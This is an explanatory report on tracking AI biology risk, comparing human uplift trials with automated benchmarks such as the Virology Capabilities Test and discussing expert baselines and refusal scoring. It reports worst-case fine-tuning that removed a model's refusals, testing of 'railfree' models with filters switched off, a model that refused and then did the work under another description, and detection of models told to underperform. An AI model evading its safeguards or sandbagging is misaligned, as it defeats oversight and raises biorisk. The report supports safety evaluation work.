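# Tracking AI biology risk with automated benchmarks between human trials

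## Why benchmarks are used between human trials

Benchmark tracking means scoring each new AI model on a fixed set of biology questions or tasks and treating the scores as a sign of how much the model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Companies and governments worry about biology because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the skills used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen. The direct way to learn whether a model helps is to have people use it and measure how well they do. These trials take many months, while new models come out every few weeks, so testers use automated benchmarks between trials.

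### Uplift and the trials that measure it

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The internet is the baseline because beginners can already find textbooks, published papers and video demonstrations there, so a model that only repeats those adds little risk.

Organisations do not all use the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the variants. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. A company that reports "uplift" in OpenAI's sense may not have run any experiment on people. The word also implies a gain, but a trial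 can find that AI access made no difference or made people perform worse.

A human uplift trial gives one group of people access to AI, gives another group only the internet, and compares their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, defined as adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, and firewalls blocked every known AI tool for the internet group. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes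 accurately to procedures lasting several days. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged it against set criteria.

When a trial randomly assigns people to two groups, one with AI and one without, the groups differ, on average, only in their access to AI. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely reason.

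Trials usually express the gap between people with and without AI as a ratio. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other, 30% over 20%, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides the odds of success instead, 30/70 over 20/80, or about 1.7. The two are nearly equal when success is rare (success rates of 3% and 2% give a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.52) but differ more as success becomes common, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate how much the AI helped.

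It is hard to keep the internet-only group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so this group may get AI help without looking for it. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Pay also matters, because safety testers worry about persistent, highly motivated people, and bored volunteers do not represent them well.

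A human trial also needs enough participants to detect a difference between groups. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, so they needed roughly 75 people in each group to be fairly sure of detecting the difference. A smaller expected gap would have required more people. Earlier laboratory studies of uplift had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

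### Benchmarks and the skill they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer scores automatically, with the share of correct answers as the score. It needs no human participants, and an evaluator can rerun it on every new model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the three benchmarks that AI companies use most often in their biological risk evaluations include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work in virology, often with images. LAB-Bench is from the research nonprofit FutureHouse, and companies use particular parts of it.

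A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually an expert baseline, which is the score that human specialists reach on the same benchmark under stated conditions. While models scored well below the specialists, companies could conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability, an inference known as a rule-out. That period has largely ended. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote about its lessons in February 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. He recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

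A score like that does not settle the matter, largely because of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* includes muscle memory and sense memory under the term, and argues that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, compares the gap between knowledge and practical skill to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving. Many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test do draw on tacit knowledge, but a model's ability to say what an experienced virologist would notice does not show that a beginner reading its answer would notice it.

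Benchmarks also leave out the beginner. Experts write the questions in technical terms and include the details that matter, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then spot wrong answers without the background to check them. A trial, unlike a benchmark, measures the model together with the person using it. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why a strong benchmark score may overstate how much practical help a model gives.

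Bad advice from the models also contributed to the gap, alongside participants' poor lab technique and poor questions. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that participants could do entirely at a computer. An automated test could in principle catch such errors. How well benchmark scores can stand in for trials depends on how much of the laboratory shortfall comes from bad advice and how much from skill that text cannot convey.

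### Four launches during one trial

The main reason for using benchmarks anyway is what Righetti calls a "fundamental timing mismatch". Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, but a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) came out while the Active Site participants were working.

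The trial's laboratory sessions ran for eight weeks, but four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. Analysis and writing took almost six months more, from the last session on 22 August 2025 to the paper's date of 18 February 2026. The result became public nearly eight months after the first session. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI has counted 17 changes at the top of that organisation's general index of model capability since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. By that measure, the typical leading model is overtaken before an eight-week trial ends.

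New model releases during a trial also make its result harder to interpret. Participants in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers added new ones as they appeared. GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 session days, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result therefore reflects a mix of models, and the newest had the least time to affect it. Fixing the list on the first day would have given a clearer result, but for models that were already falling behind.

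Trial results also become outdated as new models are released. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Anyone deciding in late 2026 whether to release a model, with only the 2025 trial as evidence, would be relying on results from models that did worse at the steps where advice mattered. Righetti proposes running trials regularly and using benchmarks for the models that appear between them.

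### What a trial and a benchmark cost

Benchmarks are not always cheaper than human trials, which weakens the price argument for using them. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial, the largest laboratory trial, at $1.9 million. He estimates the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the standard automated tests.

A fairer comparison divides each cost by the time for which the product stays useful. For a benchmark, useful life ends at saturation, the state in which scores sit so near the practical maximum that better models no longer score visibly higher. Epoch AI says that AI benchmarks in general tend to saturate within one to three years. For a trial, useful life is the time for which evaluators go on relying on the result before they run another. Simple division then gives the cost per year, in millions of dollars:

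| | Cost | Useful for 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.4 (estimate) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| LAB-Bench | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| Active Site trial | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

If a benchmark lasts two years, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and someone runs one new trial every year, the Virology Capabilities Test costs about $0.2 million a year, LAB-Bench $1.45 million and the trials $1.9 million. Righetti would call two years generous. According to him, much of the value of these tests lay in showing that models had not yet caught up with experts, and models seem to beat most such tests within months. If benchmarks last only six months, LAB-Bench costs about three times as much per year as an annual trial, but the Virology Capabilities Test is still cheaper than the trial, at $0.8 million a year.

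The inputs are rough. The figure for LAB-Bench matches a grant of $2,946,250 over two years that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended for FutureHouse to build benchmarks of biology research. If the figure comes from that grant, it covers a whole programme and overstates the cost of a single test. However, benchmarks also cost money after their questions are written. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $37,000 to measure how a group of experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test, and every run on a new model takes staff time and computing.

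An evaluator who tests twelve models a year for two years spreads the cost of LAB-Bench over 24 models, at about $120,000 each, and the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $17,000 each. A trial can spread its costs too. Righetti notes that most of them are fixed, and that giving the participants another model is straightforward once they are in place. But this works only for models that exist while the trial is running. If a model launches a week after the last session, the researchers need new participants, because the old ones have had eight weeks of practice and are no longer novices. Evaluators can run a benchmark on the new model the same afternoon. They can therefore defend calling benchmarks cheap if they mean that benchmarks are quick and that anyone can repeat them on each model. Some benchmarks also cost less money than a trial, but for others this is doubtful.

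### When a benchmark can serve as an early signal

A benchmark's speed is useful only if its scores provide information about uplift. Economists call a quantity a leading indicator if it changes before the one they care about. Building permits, for example, rise before the number of finished houses does. For a biology benchmark to be a leading indicator of trial results, evaluators must be able to rerun it on each model, its scores must change before trial results do, and the change in scores must help predict the size of the change in trial results.

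Benchmarks are attractive because they can be rerun on each new model, but it is hard to keep everything else the same between runs. A score depends on the model and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to draw out what the model can do. If one model could search the web during the test and its successor could not, the difference between their scores would reflect both the change in model and the change in set-up.

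To give useful warning, a benchmark has to rise early enough for someone to act. Righetti thinks the filters AI companies now use to block dangerous chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A benchmark that rose three weeks before uplift appeared in a trial would be little help to a company that had not started on its filters.

The most demanding requirement is that benchmark scores track how much uplift changes. Evaluators can score every model on a benchmark, but they can measure uplift in a trial for very few. To estimate uplift from scores, they need a rule that they can learn only from models with both measurements. The Active Site trial supplies one such pair, and an imprecise one, because its result reflects a mixture of models. One pair cannot show how much uplift changes as scores rise. Without more data, a ten-point rise in score is compatible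 with uplift doubling or staying the same.

A benchmark that gives early warning may be less useful for estimating how much models help people. An easy benchmark starts to rise while models are still weak, but because it is easy, it is also likely to saturate first, perhaps before the models help people in a laboratory at all. A harder benchmark can still rise when trial results start to change, but it may give little warning beforehand.

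In 2025, models had already passed experts on several benchmarks, but the trial still found no significant difference between the groups in finishing the core tasks. This could mean that benchmark scores rise well before uplift does, or that the two have little to do with each other. Telling these explanations apart requires a later trial with stronger models.

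## Choosing the benchmarks and reading their expert baselines

An evaluator has to choose which tests to run and which human score to compare the model's score with, and the choice of human score can change the conclusion as much as the choice of test. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), beat human experts on three biology tests from SecureBio but fell far short of them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Some of that difference reflects the skills involved, and some probably reflects how each group of testers built its expert baseline.

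Common benchmarks measure recall of facts, troubleshooting of failed experiments, or practical knowledge of one area of laboratory work, such as handling pathogens. These categories overlap because most questions about practical work also involve some troubleshooting.

### Tests of recall

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on pathogens, biological systems and biotechnology. The questions come from academic and professional experts, and the whole set is public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models. Meta's own coding model, which the company describes as relatively small, scored lowest. Meta gives no human score for this test, so readers cannot tell how any of the models compares with a biologist.

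GPQA is a public set of graduate-level science questions that its makers call "Google-proof" because the answers are hard to find with a web search. Evaluators sometimes use its biology questions on their own, but the full set mostly measures general ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and used the full set to check that the retraining had not damaged the model's other abilities.

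The same researchers also trained gpt-oss on GPQA's biology questions, WMDP and two other public biology sets to find out how capable a determined attacker could make the model. They measured the results on other tests, but their training shows how easily public questions can become training material. A developer who trains on a benchmark's questions, knowingly or not, can no longer learn much from the model's score on them.

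Recall tests are also a weak guide to uplift, because the internet already supplies most textbook facts. A low score on WMDP would still suggest that a model lacks the basic biology needed to give good laboratory advice, but current models do not score low on it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure knowledge that recall tests miss. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much of what makes laboratory work succeed is shared in conversations between colleagues rather than in textbooks. To collect that knowledge, SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a large virology conference. They had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was close to six years.

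68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, and the person or model answering has to say what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio gave the questions to non-experts with web access and removed any that they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

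The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The score therefore measures skill at standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio says the score does not measure how hazardous a model is.

Questions can be open-ended, but evaluators normally use a multiple-response format. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must mark all the correct ones and no others. The questions are not public.

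For the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to answer sets of questions matched to the areas in which they said they were most skilled. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared these results with several models:

| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of virologists it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
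| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

A model's score covers all 322 questions, while the experts' 22.1% covers only questions in their own specialities, so 43.8% and 22.1% are results on different sets of questions. The last column gives the fairer comparison, because it scores the model on the same questions that each virologist answered. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, before most of the public discussion of whether models had reached expert level in this field.

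The low expert score surprised SecureBio too. The correct answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models may be good at it because their training text contains the views of very many specialists. Another explanation is that some of the answers are wrong or debatable. SecureBio found a few cases in which several AIs consistently disagreed with the answer key. If the key is wrong in any of those cases, a perfect model would score below 100%.

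Both explanations affect what it means to beat the baseline. The SecureBio virologist who wrote about the results recalls that, during a PhD, solving a laboratory problem meant showing pictures and notes to several colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline experts, by contrast, had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A model that beats 22.1% has therefore beaten a typical specialist working alone for up to half an hour, but not necessarily a laboratory group.

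### Tests of finding errors in procedures

LAB-Bench, a set of tests from FutureHouse, covers many research skills, including reading figures, searching databases and recalling results from the literature. Two parts matter most for biological risk. ProtocolQA has 82 multiple-choice questions based on published laboratory procedures with steps changed or removed. The model reads about the disappointing result of the altered procedure and picks the correction. CloningScenarios tests planning with multiple-choice questions about how to copy and combine pieces of DNA.

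Both are public, so outsiders can easily check a company's figures, but people and models can also find the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some LAB-Bench questions posted in full online. ProtocolQA's procedures are published, so a model with web access might find the original and compare it with the version in the question. OpenAI blocks certain websites for this reason when it tests models with browsing.

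OpenAI also changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to short answers, which another language model grades. This is closer to how a person would use a chatbot, since someone with a failed experiment does not have a list of possible explanations that includes the right one. Wallace and colleagues give an expert baseline of 54% for this version, which is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, not the average.

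OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench goes further in avoiding published material. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had personally used in the laboratory and that could not be found online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to have changed several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each procedure, each describing a mistake in one step and the result it would produce. The questions focus on physical steps that depend on tacit knowledge. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures after quality checks.

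For the baseline, 12 other experts with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience answered one question per procedure, 52 in all. Models answer the same 52 questions. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as its indicator that a model has reached expert level.

### Tests of handling pathogens and of basic methods

SecureBio has two other tests with the same answer format as the Virology Capabilities Test. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 text-only questions about practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected as potential weapons. PhD-level specialists wrote and reviewed the 200 text-only questions in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which cover routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Neither test is public. Meta sorts its biology tests by how directly they relate to harm, and puts the molecular biology and virology tests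 under "dual-use capabilities" and the pathogen test under "high risk capabilities".

The baselines for both tests again come from experts answering questions matched to their own expertise. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on the pathogen test, and 33% is enough on the molecular biology test. The main features of the tests are as follows:

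| Test | Questions | Answer format | Authors | Access | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology part) | 1,273 | Multiple choice | Academic and professional experts | Public | None in Meta's report |
| ProtocolQA | 82 | Multiple choice, or short answer in OpenAI's version | FutureHouse, from published procedures | Public | 54% (80th percentile, short-answer version) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 in the expert comparison | Short answer | PhD scientists, for OpenAI | Uses unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts |
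| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | Mark all correct statements | 68 virologists, for SecureBio | Private | 22.1% (average) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Mark all correct statements | Subject experts, for SecureBio | Private | 31% (median) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Mark all correct statements | PhD-level specialists, for SecureBio | Private | 33% (median) |

### Why all-or-nothing scoring makes experts look weak

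The baselines of 22%, 31% and 33% look low for experts, and the scoring rule explains much of this. In SecureBio's three tests, an answer counts only if it marks every correct statement and no others. If three of a question's seven statements are correct, someone who marks those three and one more gets zero, the same as someone who marks only wrong statements.

If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all *n* statements right is *p* to the power *n*. With seven statements, the middle of the range, a person who is right about just over 80% of statements gets about 22% of questions right, which is roughly the virologists' score. A person who is right about 89% of statements gets about 44%, which is roughly o3's score. On these assumptions, a gap of eight or nine points in judging single statements becomes a gap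 of 22 points on the test. Real judgements are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the situation will get several statements wrong together, so these figures are only a guide.

The rule also makes guessing nearly useless. Someone who marks seven statements true or false at random has a 1 in 128 chance of getting them all right, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary question with four options and one correct answer. A score of 22% therefore reflects much more knowledge on SecureBio's tests than on an ordinary multiple-choice test, where random guessing would average 25%.

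Meta's results suggest that question format matters a lot for models. Its private test of laboratory knowledge has 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 that can have several. gpt-oss scored 76.5% on the single-answer questions and 42.2% on the others. All four models that Meta tested dropped by at least 30 points. The two sets contain different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the drop.

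An evaluator can make the all-or-nothing rule less strict by giving partial credit. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. On this measure, an answer with one mistake among seven statements loses much less credit than an answer with five. Reporting both scores would help a reader see whether a model's wrong answer was nearly right or far off, but the published expert baselines use the all-or-nothing rule, so only that score can be compared with them.

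### Which experts, and which of their scores

SecureBio compares models with the average or median expert, while OpenAI uses the 80th percentile on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The choice of baseline can change the date on which models seem to overtake experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the median in February 2024. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed 75% of the virologists, which is still below the 80th percentile. OpenAI's threshold would therefore have put the date at least eight months later.

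Either threshold is reasonable. A model that scores above the median gives better answers than a typical specialist, which matters if the worry is a novice who has no specialist to ask. A model that reaches the 80th percentile matches the better specialists, and a company that wants to avoid false alarms may prefer this threshold. A company that wants early warning should use the median, and one that uses the 80th percentile should at least report the median as well.

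The difference between the two thresholds also matters when interpreting gpt-oss's results. Meta found that gpt-oss scored 40.7% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, 48.1% on the pathogen test and 47.4% on the molecular biology test, all well above SecureBio's baselines. Wallace and colleagues found that it fell far short of experts at debugging procedures, even after they trained it further in that skill. Writing short answers is harder than marking statements, and language models may simply be worse at debugging. But the debugging test also compared gpt-oss with some of the best experts in their group, whereas the other tests compared it with average experts.

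OpenAI uses another kind of baseline for a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge that it created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It scores the experts' most common answer to each question, which gives a baseline of 80%. A group's most common answer is often better than its typical member's, so this is a harder standard than the average expert's score. It is also closer to the laboratory group that SecureBio's virologist described. The two tests use different formats, so comparing 80% with SecureBio's 22.1% doesn't show which test is easier.

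The number of experts matters most when the baseline is a high percentile. With 12 people, the 80th percentile falls at about the third-best score, so one or two people can determine the threshold. If the 12 were drawn at random from all such experts, the third-best would rank between the 56th and 93rd percentiles of the whole group in nine out of ten draws. A model that passes OpenAI's indicator might therefore be only slightly better than the typical expert, or better than nearly all of them. An average of 12 scores depends less on any one person, although it would still shift noticeably with a different group.

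Companies rarely show this uncertainty. Meta reports a margin of error for each model, usually six to nine points on SecureBio's tests, but gives the human baselines a margin of zero, even though they are estimates from a limited number of people. A model that scores two points above the expert baseline has not clearly beaten the experts.

### Time, tools and matching

Expert baselines also depend on working conditions. SecureBio's 15 to 30 minutes per question may be enough for a specialist to recognise a familiar problem, but it leaves little time to read papers on an unfamiliar one. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agentic tasks that need programming as well as biology, gave experts up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. More time would probably raise expert scores on SecureBio's tests, but it is unclear by how much.

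Internet access helps experts less on these tests than on a recall test, because SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching. The larger risk is that experts use AI without permission. If one virologist in five had copied o3's answers, the average score would have risen from about 22% to about 26%, and models would have looked less impressive by comparison. *ABC-Bench* guarded against this by checking screenshots of the experts' work and comparing their answers with AI-generated ones. An evaluator running a new baseline needs similar checks.

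Matching questions to specialities makes the baseline harder to beat. Virology is broad, and an expert on one family of viruses may never have used the methods that another group relies on. If SecureBio had assigned questions at random, the virologists' average would probably have been lower than 22.1%, and the models' lead would have looked larger. Matching therefore helps to answer the objection that the experts were tested outside their fields. It depends on the virologists judging their own strengths accurately, because SecureBio relied on their self-reports.

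Matching also means that the human figure reflects one specialist working in one area, while the model answers questions from every area. The comparison may therefore understate what a model offers a novice working alone, who would meet problems from several specialities and need several of these experts to get the same coverage.

Finally, an expert baseline applies only to the version and subset of a test on which it was measured. Models that cannot read images take only the 101 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on those questions, but the 22% they quote for human experts comes from the full test with images. SecureBio has since revised the test. Reflection AI used the July 2026 version, which has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, and reports an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part. These two baselines differ by only about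 one percentage point, but the gap could be larger on another test. Evaluators should record the version, the subset and the matching baseline, because a change in any of them can be mistaken for a change in the model.

### What each kind of test offers as an early signal

A good criterion for choosing a test is whether it separates people with laboratory training from people who have only the internet. If it does not, a model that does well on it has learned something that a novice could look up. Rising scores are a worse criterion because leading models are improving on all the biology tests tracked by the SecureBio dashboard that Cai presents in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

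SecureBio's tests do well by this criterion. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with no STEM background and no access to language models scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts scored about 22%. On the pathogen test, the novices scored 10.4% and the experts 31%. The novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts had. Only ten people took part in this half of the study, but the large gaps suggest that the tests measure something novices don't get from extra time and a search engine.

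Recall tests give precise scores. WMDP's biology part has 1,273 questions, which gave Meta a margin of error of about two points for each model, compared with eight or nine points on the 100-question pathogen test. Recall tests are also free and anyone can repeat them, so they are useful for checking that an evaluation is set up correctly and for spotting a model that is unexpectedly weak in biology. But models reached high scores on them early, so they reveal little about stronger models.

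Troubleshooting tests measure something closer to what a novice needs from a model. SecureBio based its questions on the problems it thought people were most likely to fail at without experienced help. Troubleshooting tests should also detect when models give less of the kind of bad advice that held back participants in the Active Site trial. Of the tests discussed here, those with short answers seem the best early signals of uplift, because the model gets no list of options to prompt it and because the better experts were still ahead in 2025, which left scores room to rise. Their weaknesses are their small size and, for TroubleshootingBench, a baseline that depends on a handful of people.

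The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers a less alarming subject but may be more relevant to trials, because trials with novices mostly use basic methods, which require the kind of knowledge it tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is the closest to the harm that companies worry about, but it is hard to check against a trial, since nobody would let novices practise on dangerous pathogens. By 2026, all 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored above its expert baseline, so passing that baseline no longer distinguishes one such model from another.

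A reasonable minimum set would be the virology test, the molecular biology test and one short-answer test of finding errors in procedures. Many other companies already report scores on the first two, so an evaluator can compare results with theirs. The third has a harder format and a higher expert threshold. An evaluator without access to private questions can use the short-answer form of ProtocolQA, as long as the model cannot look up the original procedures. WMDP is easy to add, but a high score on it should have almost no influence on the risk assessment.

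### The hands-on work that no test contains

All these tests end when the model answers. TroubleshootingBench focuses on physical steps, but each question describes them in the words of someone who has done them and knows which details matter. The virology test includes images, but someone else prepared the sample, took the picture and decided it was worth showing. In a laboratory, a novice has to do all of that and then carry out the advice by hand.

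Reflection AI similarly says that scores on the molecular biology test do not establish that a model can complete laboratory work or improve a user's results. The same limit applies to the expert baselines. The virologists who averaged 22.1% had years of research experience and could do the laboratory work themselves. A novice with o3 has access to better answers than most of those virologists gave, but lacks their laboratory skills and experience.

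## Scoring each new model and drawing the trend

To run each new model on the chosen tests, an evaluator has to make many small decisions, such as which copy of the model to use and how to count questions it declines to answer. Any of these decisions can shift a score by more than the gap between two successive models.

In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. From 2 to 9 April, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development, and switched off its biology content filters. SecureBio ran the newer checkpoint on the virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests described above, and on a fourth knowledge test, World Class Bio, which has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

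| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5's score | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | 96 | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four tests, except one specialist who had answered only two World Class Bio questions. It was the second model to beat every virologist on the virology test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of experts beaten was a useful measure for o3, but it is now 100% on that test, so later comparisons have to use the scores themselves.

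### Which version of the model to test

AI companies usually limit dangerous biology answers by training the model to refuse and by adding a separate filter that blocks requests or answers that look hazardous. An evaluator might therefore receive the model with both safeguards, with only the trained refusals, or with neither. Evaluators call the last kind "helpful-only" or "railfree".

SecureBio asks companies for a version of each model as close as possible to the one they will release, and another without filters or safety training. Testing the first shows what an ordinary user would get, while testing the second shows what someone could get after defeating the safeguards. The second version's scores are the better basis for a trend in ability, because safeguards change between releases for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

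The gap between the two versions can be very large. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next OpenAI flagship, which the company released to a limited group on 26 June 2026. The railfree version set a new record on one agentic task that the version OpenAI planned to launch refused to do. A chart of launch versions would show no ability on that task.

A model's name is not precise enough for a record, because the same model can have different scores on the same test. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Refusals cannot explain the whole difference, because leaving them out would raise the April score to 56% at most. SecureBio tested an unreleased checkpoint in April, so a later version of the model or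 a different set-up may account for the rest. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is about nine points or about 15, depending on which GPT-5.5 score an evaluator uses.

Companies can also change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch this by comparing a model's answers to 40 questions with its earlier answers to the same or similar ones. The method detected 94% to 97% of the runs in which the researchers had swapped the model or told it to underperform on everything. An evaluator who tests a public model months after its release could run a check like this before adding the score to an old series.

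### Refusals

If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores zero, even if it could have answered them correctly. A model that can answer 60% of a test's questions correctly but refuses half of them, chosen at random, scores 30% under this rule and 60% if the evaluator leaves refusals out.

Leaving refusals out is the better choice for measuring ability. LatchBio, a biology software company, does this in one of its benchmarks because a model can show ability only on questions it attempts. But the corrected score can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test, so its corrected score comes from fewer than ten questions and has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Models also tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

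An evaluator can show how much refusals affect a score by calculating the lowest and highest scores possible. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test. Suppose a model with that refusal rate answers 70% of the remaining questions correctly. Its score on the whole test would be 45.5% if it could have answered none of the refused questions and 80.5% if it could have answered all of them. That range is too wide to be of much use for comparing the model with its predecessor.

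The method of scoring refusals can also reverse a ranking. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5. SecureBio fades a model's point on its charts if the model refused more than 25% of a test, and adds a warning sign if it refused more than 90%. Publishing the raw score, the corrected score and the refusal rate together would let readers compare the models themselves.

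In agentic tasks, what counts as a refusal is less clear. GPT-5.5 partly or wholly refused 23% of its attempts at one task in *ABC-Bench*, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On ABLE, a SecureBio test of protein design with specialist software, the model began every run of one task with a refusal, then often did much of the work under another description. SecureBio's corrected score excludes every run that contains a refusal, even if the model went on to solve the task. This probably understates what a user would get from the model, because the user could ignore the refusal and read on.

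Refusals are common in ordinary biology as well. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 combinations of models and software refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks. If an evaluator tests only released models and counts refusals as wrong answers, the trend will combine changes in skill with changes in company policy, and could fall in a year when models became more capable.

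### Tools, settings and repeated runs

SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, which lets the model reason longer before it answers. In agentic tasks the model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools and passes results back to it. On *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting code with the wrong indentation. A harness that caught these mistakes would probably have raised the model's score.

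SecureBio uses identical settings for every model in its public series, which makes comparisons fair. But the best settings for one model may not be the best for another, so this can underestimate what some models can do. In June, SecureBio therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The run without Codex is easier to compare with earlier models, and the run with it is closer to what a skilled user would achieve.

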